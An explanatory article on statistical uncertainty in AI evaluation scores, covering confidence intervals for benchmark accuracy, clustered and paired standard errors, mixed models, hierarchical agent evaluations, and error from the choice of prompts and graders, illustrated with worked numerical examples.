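# Uncertainty quantification for AI evaluation scores: error bounds and propagation through learned models

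## What does an evaluation score estimate, and what counts as its error?

In an AI evaluation, an AI system attempts a set of questions or tasks, a grader marks each answer, and the average mark is the evaluation score. Developers publish scores when they release a model, and buyers and governments read them as measurements of what the model can do. Uncertainty quantification is the study of how far a measured or computed number may be from the true one. Engineers and statisticians developed its methods for physical experiments and computer simulations, and most of them apply to AI evaluation with some changes.

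*Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from the academic literature and found that statistical testing was rare. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a rule for marking the answers. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey that draws on the same review, puts the share with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests at 16%. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, so industry practice may differ. The omission of these tests matters in practice because, according to *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing evaluation results, a 2-point gap between two models on a few thousand questions is often within the noise, and two runs of the same model can differ by more than the gap between two models.

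If a system answers 200 questions and the grader marks 160 of the answers correct, its score is 80%. The error of that score has no definite meaning until someone specifies the quantity it is meant to estimate, which statisticians call the estimand. The National Research Council's *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012), a reference work on uncertainty in computer simulation, makes the same point about engineering, where a simulation may predict the average stress in a component well and the maximum stress badly, so no single statement of error covers both.

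### The score as an average

Write x for a question, f(x) for the system's answer to it, and g(f(x), x) for the mark that the grader gives. The grader needs the question as well as the answer, because "12" may be right for one question and wrong for another. For n questions x₁ to xₙ the score is

S = (1/n) · Σ g(f(xᵢ), xᵢ)

In the invented case n is 200, each mark is 0 or 1, and the marks add up to 160.

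The letter f stands for the model together with the wording of the prompt, the tools the system may use, its time limits, and the sampling temperature, which sets how much chance enters the model's choice of words. Changing any of these changes f. Because of chance, f can also give different answers to the same question on different runs. The letter g stands for the grader, which may be a person, a second language model, or a program that compares the answer with an answer key. All of these make mistakes.

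Let m(x) be the average mark the system would receive on question x over infinitely many attempts. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits each observed mark into m(x) and a random part with mean zero.

### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2026, distinguishes two estimands that evaluators often conflate. Benchmark accuracy is performance on a fixed benchmark, and generalized accuracy is performance on all the potential questions similar to those in it. In the notation above, benchmark accuracy B is the average of m(x) over the 200 questions in the test, and generalized accuracy G is the average over the wider population of questions.

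Now give the invented case some hidden facts. On 138 of the 200 questions the system is right every time, on 22 it is wrong every time, and on the remaining 40 it is right half the time. Its benchmark accuracy is (138 + 20)/200, or 79%. Over the whole population of similar questions it would get 75%. The score of 80% is then 1 point too high as an estimate of benchmark accuracy and 5 points too high as an estimate of generalized accuracy. In symbols,

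S − G = (S − B) + (B − G)

which here reads 5 = 1 + 4. The 1 point is luck in the answers, and running the test again and averaging will wear it down. The 4 points are luck in the questions. Averaging a thousand runs on the same 200 questions would leave them exactly where they are.

The typical size of the error also differs. Its usual measure is the standard error, which is the standard deviation of an estimate over repeated measurements. If the evaluator repeats the test with the same 200 questions, only the 40 uncertain ones vary. They behave like 40 coin tosses, so the standard error is about 1.6 points. If the evaluator draws 200 new questions each time, the standard error is about 3.1 points.

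For both kinds of accuracy, evaluators commonly estimate the error by dividing the standard deviation of the marks by the square root of the number of questions. For 160 right answers out of 200, this gives 2.8 points. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work by Keller and colleagues, explains that this method gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy but needlessly wide ones for benchmark accuracy. In the invented case, 2.8 is close to the 3.1 points for generalized accuracy and far above the 1.6 for benchmark accuracy. The choice between the two accuracies can also change the result of a comparison. On GPQA-Diamond, a benchmark of questions in biology, chemistry and physics, some pairs of language models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

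Two tests with the same average score can also differ in how much of their error comes from the choice of questions and how much from randomness between runs. NIST describes a set of language models that averaged roughly 83% on each of two tasks, solving word problems about small tables and judging whether logical arguments are valid. The models were fairly consistent across runs on any single table question, but their performance varied a lot between table questions. The logic task showed the opposite pattern. Extra runs would therefore improve precision more on the logic task, while extra questions would improve it more on the table task.

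NIST sensibly lets the evaluator choose between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. A developer who wants to know whether an update broke anything on a fixed in-house test needs benchmark accuracy. Anyone who makes a claim about a system's skill at chemistry is talking about generalized accuracy, and must also assume that the questions were drawn at random from a population that Miller describes as hypothetical, infinite and unseen. Benchmark builders seldom draw questions from such a population. *EvalSafetyGap* reports that 27% of the reviewed benchmarks relied at least partly on convenience sampling, which means taking whatever questions were easy to get. An evaluator can still compute an interval in such a case, but it applies to an imaginary population that resembles the benchmark, and a user's questions may not belong to that population. *L2-Bench* (2026), a test of language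 models in second-language education, states its sampling assumption explicitly. It treats its 1,000 tasks as a draw from a hypothetical population of language-education tasks, scores each task over three runs, and reports a standard error with one part for the tasks and another for the answers and their judging.

### Random error, systematic error and error bounds

The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), which maintains the international vocabulary of measurement, defines random error as the component of error that varies unpredictably across repeated measurements, and systematic error as the component that stays constant or varies predictably. The National Research Council illustrates the difference with people timing a bowling ball as it falls from a tower. Slips of the thumb scatter the readings around the true time. A stopwatch that runs fast shifts all the readings in the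 same direction, and timing more drops does not remove that shift.

Whether an error is random or systematic depends on what counts as a repetition. In the invented case, the error from which questions were drawn is random if each repetition uses new questions, and systematic if each uses the same 200. If an evaluator runs the same 200 questions ten times and gets ten scores near 79%, each score overstates generalized accuracy by about 4 points, despite their agreement.

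Other systematic errors also remain when an evaluator uses fresh questions. If the system's training data included the test questions, the score will overstate its performance on new ones; *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) compares this to a student receiving the exam paper beforehand. For this reason, a NIST testing programme announced in July 2026 keeps its datasets away from model developers, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. An evaluator can correct for a systematic error of known size, but the standard error doesn't reflect an unknown one, so a badly biased score can have a very small standard error.

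A confidence interval turns a standard error into a range, usually the score plus or minus about two standard errors for a 95% interval. The 95% describes the procedure. Over many repetitions, 95% of the intervals should contain the true value, which stays fixed, as the National Research Council notes in its glossary. Coverage is the share of repetitions in which the interval contains the true value, and it can fall well below the stated level. If an evaluator's standard error is half the size it should be, a nominal 95% interval covers the true value only about 67% of the time, even when the errors are normally distributed and there is no bias.

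An error bound is stronger than an estimate of the error. It is a limit that the error cannot exceed, with certainty or with a stated probability, as long as the assumptions hold. Suppose an auditor can guarantee that the grader misjudged at most 10 of the 200 answers. Correct marking would then have given between 150 and 170 right answers, so the marking error is at most 5 percentage points. If the auditor only estimates that the grader misjudged about 10, the real number might be 3 or 25, and 5 points is a typical size that the error may well exceed.

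Engineers would prefer guaranteed bounds on error but often have to settle for estimates. The National Research Council found that methods existed for tight two-sided bounds on the numerical error in solving linear elliptic equations, a well-behaved class, but not for problems with nonlinearity, interacting physical processes or randomness. Worst-case bounds are available for more problems, but the council warns that they are often too conservative to be informative. Similarly, in AI evaluation, a bound that assumes very little tends to be wide.

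The following table lists the main places where error enters the invented score.

| Source of error | How it affects the score of 80% | Would a rerun on the same questions reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of questions | Another 200 questions would have been harder or easier | No |
| Random answers | The system gets some questions right only part of the time | Yes |
| Prompt and settings | Another wording or setting changes many answers at once | Only if the evaluator varies them |
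| Grader | Right answers fail, or wrong ones pass | Only where the grader is inconsistent |
| Answer key | The reference answer is wrong, and graders who rely on it repeat the mistake | No |
| Distribution shift | Users ask questions unlike those in the test | No |
| Selection of the best result | The tester tried several versions and reported the highest score | In part: the lucky answers fade, the lucky questions stay |

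Most entries in the last column are some form of "no", so a tight cluster of repeated scores is weak evidence of accuracy. On distribution shift, *NIST benchmark reliability*, a response to NIST's draft guidance on benchmarks, draws on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models. It cites a growing number of field reports of a gap between benchmark performance and results in deployment, though it describes its findings as preliminary. Selection is harder to detect because the winning version's scores show no sign of it. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) cites earlier work by Dror and colleagues on a closely related problem, in which researchers make many comparisons without correcting for their number and so report too many differences that are not real.

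The uncertainty of a score is different from the confidence a system reports in each of its answers. A language model can label an answer "90% sure", and researchers can study its behaviour by checking whether answers with that label are right nine times in ten. The uncertainty of a score is a property of the measurement, and it exists even if the system never reports a confidence. A system that reported 99% confidence in each of its 200 answers and got 160 right would be badly overconfident, but the usual standard error of its score would still be 2.8 points.

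### Propagation, smoothness and dimension

Uncertainty quantification includes two operations from engineering. Error estimation, discussed so far, means estimating how far a number may be from its estimand. Propagation means calculating the uncertainty of a result computed from uncertain inputs.

In the National Research Council's falling-ball example of propagation, experimenters can drop a ball from at most 60 metres but want to predict the time of a 100-metre fall. They use the model t = √(2h/a), where h is the height and a is the acceleration due to gravity, and pretend to know only that a lies between 8 and 12 metres per second squared. Putting both ends of that range into the formula gives a predicted time between 4.1 and 5.0 seconds. Timed drops from 10 to 50 metres narrow the range for a, and therefore the range for t. When the formula is too complicated for this shortcut, the analyst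 can use the Monte Carlo method, which means drawing many random values of the input, computing the output for each and looking at the spread. Evaluators face the same problem whenever they feed scores into a further calculation, such as a curve relating success to task length.

Propagating uncertainty through a formula assumes that the formula is correct. The formula here ignores air resistance, which hardly matters for a bowling ball at these speeds but would matter for a basketball. Although a check at 60 metres agreed with the prediction, the National Research Council concludes that it is hard to formally quantify how much confidence to place in the 100-metre figure. Claims about untested conditions tend to have this problem, and its severity depends largely on two properties.

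Smoothness means that small changes in the input produce only small changes in the output. If a surveyor measures the height of the ground at two posts ten metres apart in a meadow, the height between them will be close to the two readings. But if there may be a quarry between the posts, the surveyor can infer almost nothing about the middle from those readings. Lipschitz constants, discussed later, give a numerical limit on how steep the ground can be.

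Dimension is the number of independent coordinates needed to describe an input. If only height matters when a bowling ball is dropped, a drop from 35 metres lies between tests at 30 and 40. If air temperature, humidity, wind, spin and the ball's material also matter, a new drop will almost certainly combine them in a way that does not lie between earlier tests. According to the National Research Council, if features are left out, two cases may look alike when they differ in something important, but if all are included, essentially every new case lies outside past experience. Questions in ordinary language vary in far more ways than bowling ball drops do.

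An evaluator who draws 200 questions at random from a population can calculate a standard error for the average score using only the spread of the marks and the number of questions. They don't need to know how many coordinates describe a question, or whether a small change of wording can turn a right answer into a wrong one. But to bound the error in predicting whether the system will get one particular untested question right, they usually need performance to vary smoothly across questions and the number of coordinates to be manageable.

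## How large is the error from a finite set of questions?

An evaluator can estimate the typical size of this error from the marks alone. Suppose the n questions are independent random draws from the population, and write σ² for the variance of a single mark. The variances of independent quantities add up, so the total of n marks has variance nσ². Dividing the total by n to get the score S divides its variance by n², which leaves

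Var(S) = σ²/n, and therefore a standard error of σ/√n.

If every mark is 0 or 1, σ² equals G(1 − G), where G is the generalized accuracy. The evaluator doesn't know G, so they use the score instead. For the invented system with 160 right answers out of 200, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/200), the same 2.8 percentage points as before. Because of the square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many questions.

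### Intervals for a single score

To turn a standard error into a range, the evaluator needs to know how scores are distributed around G. By the central limit theorem, when n is large, the average of n independent draws from any distribution with finite variance approximately follows a normal curve. About 95% of a normal curve lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre, so the 95% interval is 80% ± 5.5 percentage points, or 74.5% to 85.5%.

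This calculation uses the standard error that would apply if G were exactly 80%. Edwin Wilson's interval of 1927 avoids that shortcut by testing each possible value of G with its own standard error. It contains every G for which

(S − G)² ≤ 1.96² · G(1 − G)/n.

Solving the quadratic gives a range of 73.9% to 85.0%. The range extends further below 80% than above it because scores vary more when the true accuracy is 74% (standard error 3.1 points) than when it is 85% (2.5 points).

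Wilson's interval still relies on the normal curve. The Clopper–Pearson interval of 1934 uses exact binomial probabilities. It excludes any G for which the probability of getting 160 or more right answers, or the probability of getting 160 or fewer, is below 2.5%. The resulting interval runs from 73.8% to 85.3%. Its coverage is at least 95% for every n and every G, but it is usually a little wider than necessary.

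To compute a bootstrap interval, the evaluator draws 200 marks with replacement from the 200 observed, averages them, repeats this thousands of times, and takes the range covering the middle 95% of the averages. For a simple score, the result is close to the normal interval.

A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a probability distribution describing what the evaluator believed about G before the test. If the prior treats all values from 0 to 100% as equally likely, the updated distribution after 160 right and 40 wrong answers is a Beta distribution with parameters 161 and 41. Its middle 95% agrees with Wilson's interval to about a tenth of a point. Unlike a confidence interval, this "credible interval" contains G with 95% probability, given the prior and the marks.

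Hoeffding's 1963 inequality applies to any marks between 0 and 1, including partial marks. It states that the probability that S differs from G by t or more is at most 2·exp(−2nt²). Setting this bound equal to 5% and solving for t gives √(ln 40/(2n)), which is 9.6 points for 200 questions.

| Method | Range for 160 out of 200 | Conditions besides independent random draws |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 74.5% to 85.5% | Many questions, and a true accuracy not too near 0 or 100% |
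| Bootstrap | About the same | The observed marks resemble the population's |
| Wilson | 73.9% to 85.0% | Marks of 0 or 1; approximate, but good on small tests |
| Clopper–Pearson | 73.8% to 85.3% | Marks of 0 or 1 |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | Almost the same as Wilson | Marks of 0 or 1, and a defensible prior |
| Hoeffding | 70.4% to 89.6% | Marks between 0 and 1 |

Hoeffding's bound is wide because it has to hold for every distribution of marks. The variance is largest when half the marks are 0 and half are 1, and using that variance in the normal formula widens ±5.5 to ±6.9. The remaining width comes from the exponential in the bound, which overstates how often large misses occur. Even if G were 50%, a score from 200 questions would miss it by 9.6 points or more in fewer than 1% of tests. For right-or-wrong marks, the Clopper–Pearson interval also gives a guarantee and is much narrower,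 so Hoeffding's bound is mainly useful when graders give partial marks and nobody knows how those marks are distributed.

These calculations rely on the random draw, which makes the tested questions representative of the untested ones on average. They do not depend on how smooth the system is or how many dimensions its inputs have. The intervals are valid only if the draws were random and independent. In the invented case they were, and all six intervals contain the hidden generalized accuracy of 75%, though some only just.

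### The dispute over small tests

Miller recommends the normal approximation and regards the bootstrap as unnecessary for ordinary scores, since the central limit theorem applies to any evaluation with many questions and marks of finite variance. In *Position*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) object that many newer tests have few questions. Questions that require experts are expensive to write and check, so specialised benchmarks often have only tens or hundreds. For example, MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, has 75 tasks.

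On a very small test, the normal formula can give obviously wrong intervals. If a system gets 19 of 20 questions right, the formula gives an interval from 85% to 105%, while Wilson's interval runs from 76% to 99%. If the system gets all 20 right, the normal interval has zero width.

Detecting less visible failures requires a simulation in which the true accuracy is known. Bowyer and colleagues drew 100 true accuracies uniformly between 0 and 1, generated 200 datasets for each one at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), and checked how often each kind of interval contained the true accuracy. With 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals from the normal approximation contained it 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals also fell short of their stated coverage, especially on the smaller datasets. Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to their stated coverage at every size, and Clopper–Pearson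 intervals were too wide.

The 92.5% is an average over all true accuracies, including those near 0 and 1, where the normal approximation is worst, so it doesn't apply directly to a system that scores 80%. The good result for the Bayesian intervals is less impressive because their prior was the same uniform distribution from which the simulation drew the true accuracies, which guarantees the right average coverage. The additional runs, in which the prior and the simulation differed, are a fairer test. When the true accuracies clustered around 83%, for example, the Bayesian intervals were too wide on small datasets, but less so as the datasets grew. Wilson's interval needs no prior, so it is the safer default for a single score.

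Bowyer and colleagues accept that the normal approximation works for tests with thousands of questions, where they claim only that the alternatives do no worse. They do not say how many questions make the approximation reliable. Miller suggests that new evaluations should have at least 1,000 questions, so the two positions conflict only over tests of a few hundred questions or fewer. On the invented test of 200 questions, the limits of the normal and Wilson intervals differ by about half a point, which is small compared with most other errors in a score. The difference is large on a test of 20, and standard software computes Wilson's interval in one line, so there is little reason to use the normal formula for a single small test.

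### Luck in the questions and luck in the answers

The variance of a mark has two parts. One is the variance of m(x), the system's average mark on a question, from one question to another. The other is the average variance of repeated answers to the same question, here called v. If the system answers each question K times and the evaluator averages the marks, only the answer part shrinks:

Var(S) = (Var(m) + v/K)/n.

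Suppose the population had the same mix of questions as the invented test, with 69% always answered correctly, 11% always answered incorrectly and 20% answered correctly half the time. Then Var(m) is 0.116 and v is 0.05, so about 70% of the variance comes from the choice of questions. Collecting four answers per question instead of one would lower the standard error from 2.9 points to 2.5, and an unlimited number would lower it only to 2.4. Collecting one answer to each of 800 different questions, rather than four answers to each of 200, would lower it to 1.4.

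Resampling helps more when the system is unsure about more questions. Miller works out a case in which m(x) is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so Var(m) is 1/12 and v is 1/6. Collecting K answers per question then multiplies the variance of the score by (1 + 2/K)/3. Two answers remove a third of the variance and four remove half, but no number of answers can remove more than two thirds. An evaluator can collect several answers per question in a pilot run to find out which case is closer to their own.

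When a test has 200 questions and each is answered four times, the correct standard error comes from averaging the four marks on each question and then using the 200 averages. In this example it is 2.5 points. Treating the 800 marks as independent draws would wrongly give 1.4 points.

For multiple-choice questions that the system answers without written reasoning, Miller recommends recording the probability the model assigns to the correct option instead of sampling an answer. This removes v. He advises against lowering the sampling temperature to reduce v. At temperature zero the model always gives its most likely answer, so on a true-or-false test it always gets a question right if it previously did so 60% of the time, and always gets it wrong if it was previously right 40% of the time. If m(x) was evenly spread between 0 and 1 before, Var(m) triples from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance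 is then the same as for a single answer at the original temperature, and sampling more answers per question no longer reduces it. Lowering the temperature can also change the expected accuracy, which rises from 67% to 75% in his second example.

### Questions that come in groups

Many benchmarks ask several questions about one passage of text, or translate one question into several languages. A system that misreads the passage is likely to get several answers wrong at once, so the marks are no longer independent. Miller applies a correction from the social sciences, the clustered standard error:

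SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) · Σ (sᵢ − S)(sⱼ − S),

where sᵢ is the mark on question i and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different questions in the same group. If marks within a group tend to be high or low together, most of the products are positive and the error grows. If they are unrelated, the products roughly cancel.

The correction for clustering can be large. DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. For one Anthropic model or set of models, the simple standard error was 0.44 points and the clustered one was 1.34. The clustered variance is about nine times as large, so the 9,622 questions give about as much precision as roughly 1,000 independent ones. On MGSM, which presents 250 school mathematics problems in ten languages each, the correction raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 points. On RACE-H, another reading test, it raised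 the standard error only from 0.46 to 0.51.

Suppose the invented 200 questions came as five questions on each of 40 passages, with a correlation of 0.3 between marks on the same passage. The variance would be 1 + 4 × 0.3, or 2.2, times as large, and the 95% interval would widen from ±5.5 to ±8.2 points. The evaluator could no longer apply Hoeffding's bound to the 200 marks, because they would not be independent. The bound would still apply to the 40 passage averages if the passages are independent, but it would be ±21 points.

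Clustered standard errors also rely on the central limit theorem, but the relevant sample size is the number of groups rather than the number of questions. In clustered simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, neither the simple nor the clustered normal interval had the stated coverage on small tests. Intervals from a Bayesian model that represented the groups did, and their coverage stayed close to the stated level when the researchers changed the distribution of true accuracies.

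### Comparing two systems on the same questions

Most readers of a score want to know whether one system is better than another. Suppose a second system gets 174 of the 200 questions right, or 87%. If the evaluator treats the two scores as independent, the standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, which is 3.7 points. The difference is 7 ± 7.2 points, so the interval includes zero.

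This throws away information, because both systems answered the same questions. Luck in the questions affects both scores in the same direction, and some of it cancels in the difference:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2·Cov(A, B).

The evaluator subtracts the first system's mark from the second's on each question and computes the standard error of the 200 differences. Suppose the second system was right and the first wrong on 22 questions, and the reverse happened on 8. The standard error falls to 2.7 points and the interval becomes 7 ± 5.3, which excludes zero. This calculation uses the existing marks on individual questions, which leaderboards often leave out.

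*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) measured the gain on more than a hundred thousand pairs of models. On many benchmarks, the standard error of a paired difference was about the same as that of a single score. The invented comparison fits this rule of thumb, with a standard error of 2.7 points for the paired difference and 2.8 for a single score. A reader who sees only two scores near 80% on a 200-question test can therefore treat a gap below about 5.5 points as within the noise.

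Pairing becomes much more powerful in combination with repeated answers. HumanEval is a set of 164 programming problems. For models that solve about half of them, Wang gives these smallest differences that would count as significant at the 5% level:

| Method | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|
| Separate scores, one answer per problem | 11 points |
| Separate scores, many answers averaged | 8 points |
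| Paired, one answer per problem | 8 points |
| Paired, many answers averaged | 2 to 4 points |

Pairing cancels much of the error from the choice of questions, because the same questions tend to be hard for different language models. Averaging removes the error from randomness in the answers. Each method leaves the other source of error in place, so using both reduces the total error much more than using either alone. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the question part of the paired standard error was typically less than half the answer part, so averaging could reduce the standard error substantially.

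Wang warns that a statistically significant difference may be of no practical interest. With enough answers per question, an evaluator can show that a model with 61% accuracy on every question is significantly better than one with 60%. Average accuracy may also be the wrong measure. Suppose model A solves every problem in 10% of its attempts, while model B always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. B has the higher average, 50% against 10%, but a user who can check answers reliably and try many times would eventually solve everything with A and only half with B. Wang also notes that the measurements cover only benchmarks with correct answers and omit the correction for grouped questions.

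An evaluator can use the same formulas to work out in advance how many questions a comparison needs. Miller assumes two systems whose average marks are evenly spread across questions and have a correlation of 0.5, and he ignores randomness in the answers. The test then needs about 969 questions to detect a true difference of 3 points 80% of the time, with a 5% rate of false alarms. If answers are also random and the test has only 198 questions, the smallest difference it can detect this reliably is 13.2 points with one answer per question and 7.5 points with ten.

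Comparing many systems raises the requirement further, because the evaluator must correct for the number of comparisons. *evalci* reanalyses published scores for nine models on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark with 14,042 questions. After correcting for the 36 pairwise comparisons among the models, it found that three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant. Those gaps were 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points, each more than two standard errors, so each would have been significant as a single comparison. The reanalysis had to treat the scores as unpaired because marks on individual questions were not public, and a paired analysis might well have separated more of the models.

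### Mixed models

Keller and colleagues propose going a step further and fitting one statistical model to the marks of all systems on all questions. They use generalized linear mixed models, which are common in other sciences but rare in AI evaluation. In a simple version, the probability P that system i answers question j correctly satisfies

ln(P/(1 − P)) = aᵢ − dⱼ,

where aᵢ is the ability of the system and dⱼ the difficulty of the question. The model treats the difficulties as random draws from a bell-shaped distribution whose spread it estimates from the data. A system's generalized accuracy is then its average P over that whole distribution, including difficulties that no question in the test happens to have.

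NIST tried this on 22 language models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. On GPQA-Diamond, the simple average of the marks gave the widest intervals for generalized accuracy. Averaging repeated trials on each question narrowed them, and the mixed model narrowed them further. All three methods gave similar central estimates. The difficulty estimates showed that chemistry questions were especially hard for the models, and the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to which questions the models got wrong.

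The extra precision comes from extra assumptions. In the simple version, a question that is hard for one system must be correspondingly hard for all the others. This assumption fails if one system has memorised part of the benchmark or is unusually good at chemistry, unless the analyst adds terms for such effects. The difficulties must also roughly follow the assumed distribution, and the questions must still be a random sample. NIST claims the gain only for well-specified models and notes that analysts can check some of the assumptions against the data. Without those checks, the narrower interval could understate the uncertainty.

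### Agents and nested tasks

Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps with tools. Tests of agents tend to have few tasks and many attempts at each, which makes it easy to overstate the amount of data. If an agent makes 20 attempts at each of 10 tasks, always succeeding at eight and always failing at two, it succeeds in 160 of 200 attempts. The standard error is about 13 percentage points because the sample contains only 10 independent tasks. Treating all 200 attempts as independent would give a standard error of 2.8 points.

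*Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) covers tests of agents that operate ordinary software, with several scenarios for each application, several configurations of each scenario and several attempts at each configuration. A bootstrap that resamples only the attempts ignores the variation from which scenarios and configurations were chosen and, according to the paper, dramatically understates the uncertainty. The paper proposes a hierarchical bootstrap, which resamples scenarios within each application, then configurations within the chosen scenarios, then attempts within those configurations, and recomputes the overall result each time. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) notes that averaging pass rates from attempts up to whole scenarios is easy, but carrying the uncertainty up through the same levels takes more care when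 each scenario has few instances.

The main alternative to a hierarchical bootstrap is a Bayesian hierarchical model, which estimates the variation at each level and uses data from other tasks to improve the estimates for tasks with little data. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) compares the two methods. The Bayesian model can represent correlations between tasks, which the paper's bootstrap ignores, and prior information can stabilize the estimate for a task with few questions. But prior knowledge about performance is hard to express as a distribution, and the model is harder to compute than the bootstrap.

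The 2026 paper *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compared simple intervals, a bootstrap over individual items, a bootstrap over clusters, and Bayesian hierarchical models on question-answering benchmarks and an agent benchmark. The first two methods ignored the hierarchical structure and gave biased estimates that could make models look significantly different when they were not. The cluster bootstrap accounted for the structure, but its central estimates on the agent benchmark shifted substantially with the amount of data. The Bayesian models' estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data. This stability does not by itself show that the estimates were accurate, since a strong prior would also hold them steady. However, on the question-answering benchmarks, the paper also found the Bayesian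 estimates less biased.

### What official guidance asks evaluators to report

In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union, published *Best Practice*, a guide for independent evaluators. It builds on *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft that NIST, the US standards institute, opened for comment until the end of March. The network asks evaluators to report results with standard errors, confidence intervals or credible intervals, run several trials per question, and use power analysis where possible to choose the number of questions. It also asks them to document the metric and how they combined repeated trials. The network warns that answers can vary even at temperature zero, for instance because of how a provider batches requests.

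The guidance doesn't specify which interval to use, so an evaluator with 20 questions could follow it and still publish the normal approximation. It also excludes the interpretation of results and most problems specific to agent evaluations, although it says many of its practices apply to agents.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends that evaluators who adjust prompts and settings do so on separate questions, and suggests keeping only 20 to 30% of the questions for the final score as a starting point. This guards against tuning the system to the test, but it would leave 40 to 60 of the invented test's 200 questions. At a score of 80%, the normal interval would widen from ±5.5 points to between ±10 and ±12. The test would also be small enough for the warnings about that interval to apply, so the choice of interval would matter more. The network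 calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute size of the tuning set is usually what matters, so an evaluator with a large benchmark could keep a much greater share for the final score.

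## How much do the prompt and the choice of grader move the score?

In the invented test, an evaluator uses one prompt template and one grader for all 200 questions. If the template suits the system and raises its accuracy by 2 points on average, adding more questions won't remove those 2 points from the score. In effect, the whole test is one group of related questions. The usual standard error doesn't reflect this shift, because it depends on how much the marks differ from one another, and a shift shared by all of them barely changes those differences.

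### Variance that more questions do not remove

Suppose the evaluator instead uses V prompts and M graders, and marks all N questions under every combination. The estimand is now the average mark over a population of questions, a population of prompts and a population of graders. The variance of the score around it is

Var(S) = σ²(question)/N + σ²(prompt)/V + σ²(grader)/M + interactions.

An interaction is an effect of a particular combination, such as a wording that helps on some questions and hurts on others.

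| Source of variance | Meaning | Divided by |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Some questions are harder than others under every prompt and grader | N |
| Prompt | Some prompts raise or lower the average over all questions | V |
| Grader | Some graders are more lenient than others overall | M |
| Question × prompt | A wording helps on some questions and hurts on others | N × V |
| Question × grader | Graders disagree about particular answers | N × M |
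| Prompt × grader | A grader favours the style of answer that one prompt produces | V × M |
| Remaining randomness | The same combination gets different marks on different attempts | The total number of marks |

With one prompt and one grader, the usual standard error includes every term with N in its divisor, because those terms all add to the spread of the marks. It omits the prompt, grader and prompt × grader terms.

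At a score of 80%, the standard deviation of a single mark is 0.4. If the standard deviation between prompts is 0.02, or 2 points, and we ignore graders for now, then with 200 questions and one prompt the variance is 0.16/200 + 0.0004. This gives a standard error of 3.5 points instead of the usual 2.8, so the usual interval of ±5.5 points covers the true value about 89% of the time.

| Questions, all with one prompt | Usual 95% interval | Its actual coverage | Interval needed for 95% coverage |
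|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | ±5.5 points | 89% | ±6.8 points |
| 2,000 | ±1.8 points | 58% | ±4.3 points |
| 20,000 | ±0.6 points | 22% | ±4.0 points |

Adding questions lowers coverage because it narrows the interval around a centre that the prompt has shifted. With one prompt, an interval that accounts for this shift cannot be narrower than ±3.9 points, however many questions there are. Five prompts would lower that limit to ±1.8 points.

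### Measurements of the whole variance

In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (first released in April 2026), Messing calls the combined error from all these sources "total evaluation error". The method comes from generalizability theory, which psychologists developed for tests marked by several raters.

The safety study used 141 items, each a request and a system's reply. Three language models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) judged whether each reply was safe. Each model judged every reply eight times under each combination of five wordings of the grading instructions and three temperatures, for a total of about 50,000 judgements. The study varied the grader's prompt but not the system's. Disagreement between graders about particular items accounted for about 44% of the variance of a single judgement, randomness between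 repetitions for 28%, and differences between the items for 18%.

Messing then treated each of the 45 combinations of grader, wording and temperature as if an evaluator had used only that one. The usual 95% interval contained the average over all combinations in 80% of cases, compared with 93% for an interval that allowed for the choice of combination. In a second study, the same graders rated how conservative 150 political responses were on a scale from 1 to 5. The usual interval contained the overall average in only 49% of cases, while the adjusted interval again contained it in 93%.

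The ideology result shows how a small part of the variance in single ratings can dominate the error in an average score. The choice of grader accounted for only 1.7% of the variance of a single rating, while the parts that vary from item to item made up nearly 98%. Averaging over 150 items reduces those parts to about 0.65% of the original variance but leaves the grader's 1.7% unchanged.

This also casts doubt on one of Messing's explanations, that coverage is low on the safety items because the graders disagree about particular items. If that disagreement is independent from item to item, its effect on the average score shrinks as items are added, and the usual interval already allows for it. A grader that is lenient overall is a more likely cause, and the ideology ratings support this. Disagreement about particular items made up 12.8% of the variance of a single ideology rating, but averaging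 over 150 items reduces that to about 0.09%, while the choice of grader contributes 1.7%.

The coverage figures are rough. Rates of 80% and 49% correspond to 36 and 22 of the 45 combinations, and all 45 use the same three graders, so three others might have given quite different rates. Every combination also used the same items. If an evaluator had to draw new items, the same interval would have to cover that additional error. Stronger graders may not solve the problem. In a separate check, three frontier models disagreed more about particular safety items than the original three graders did.

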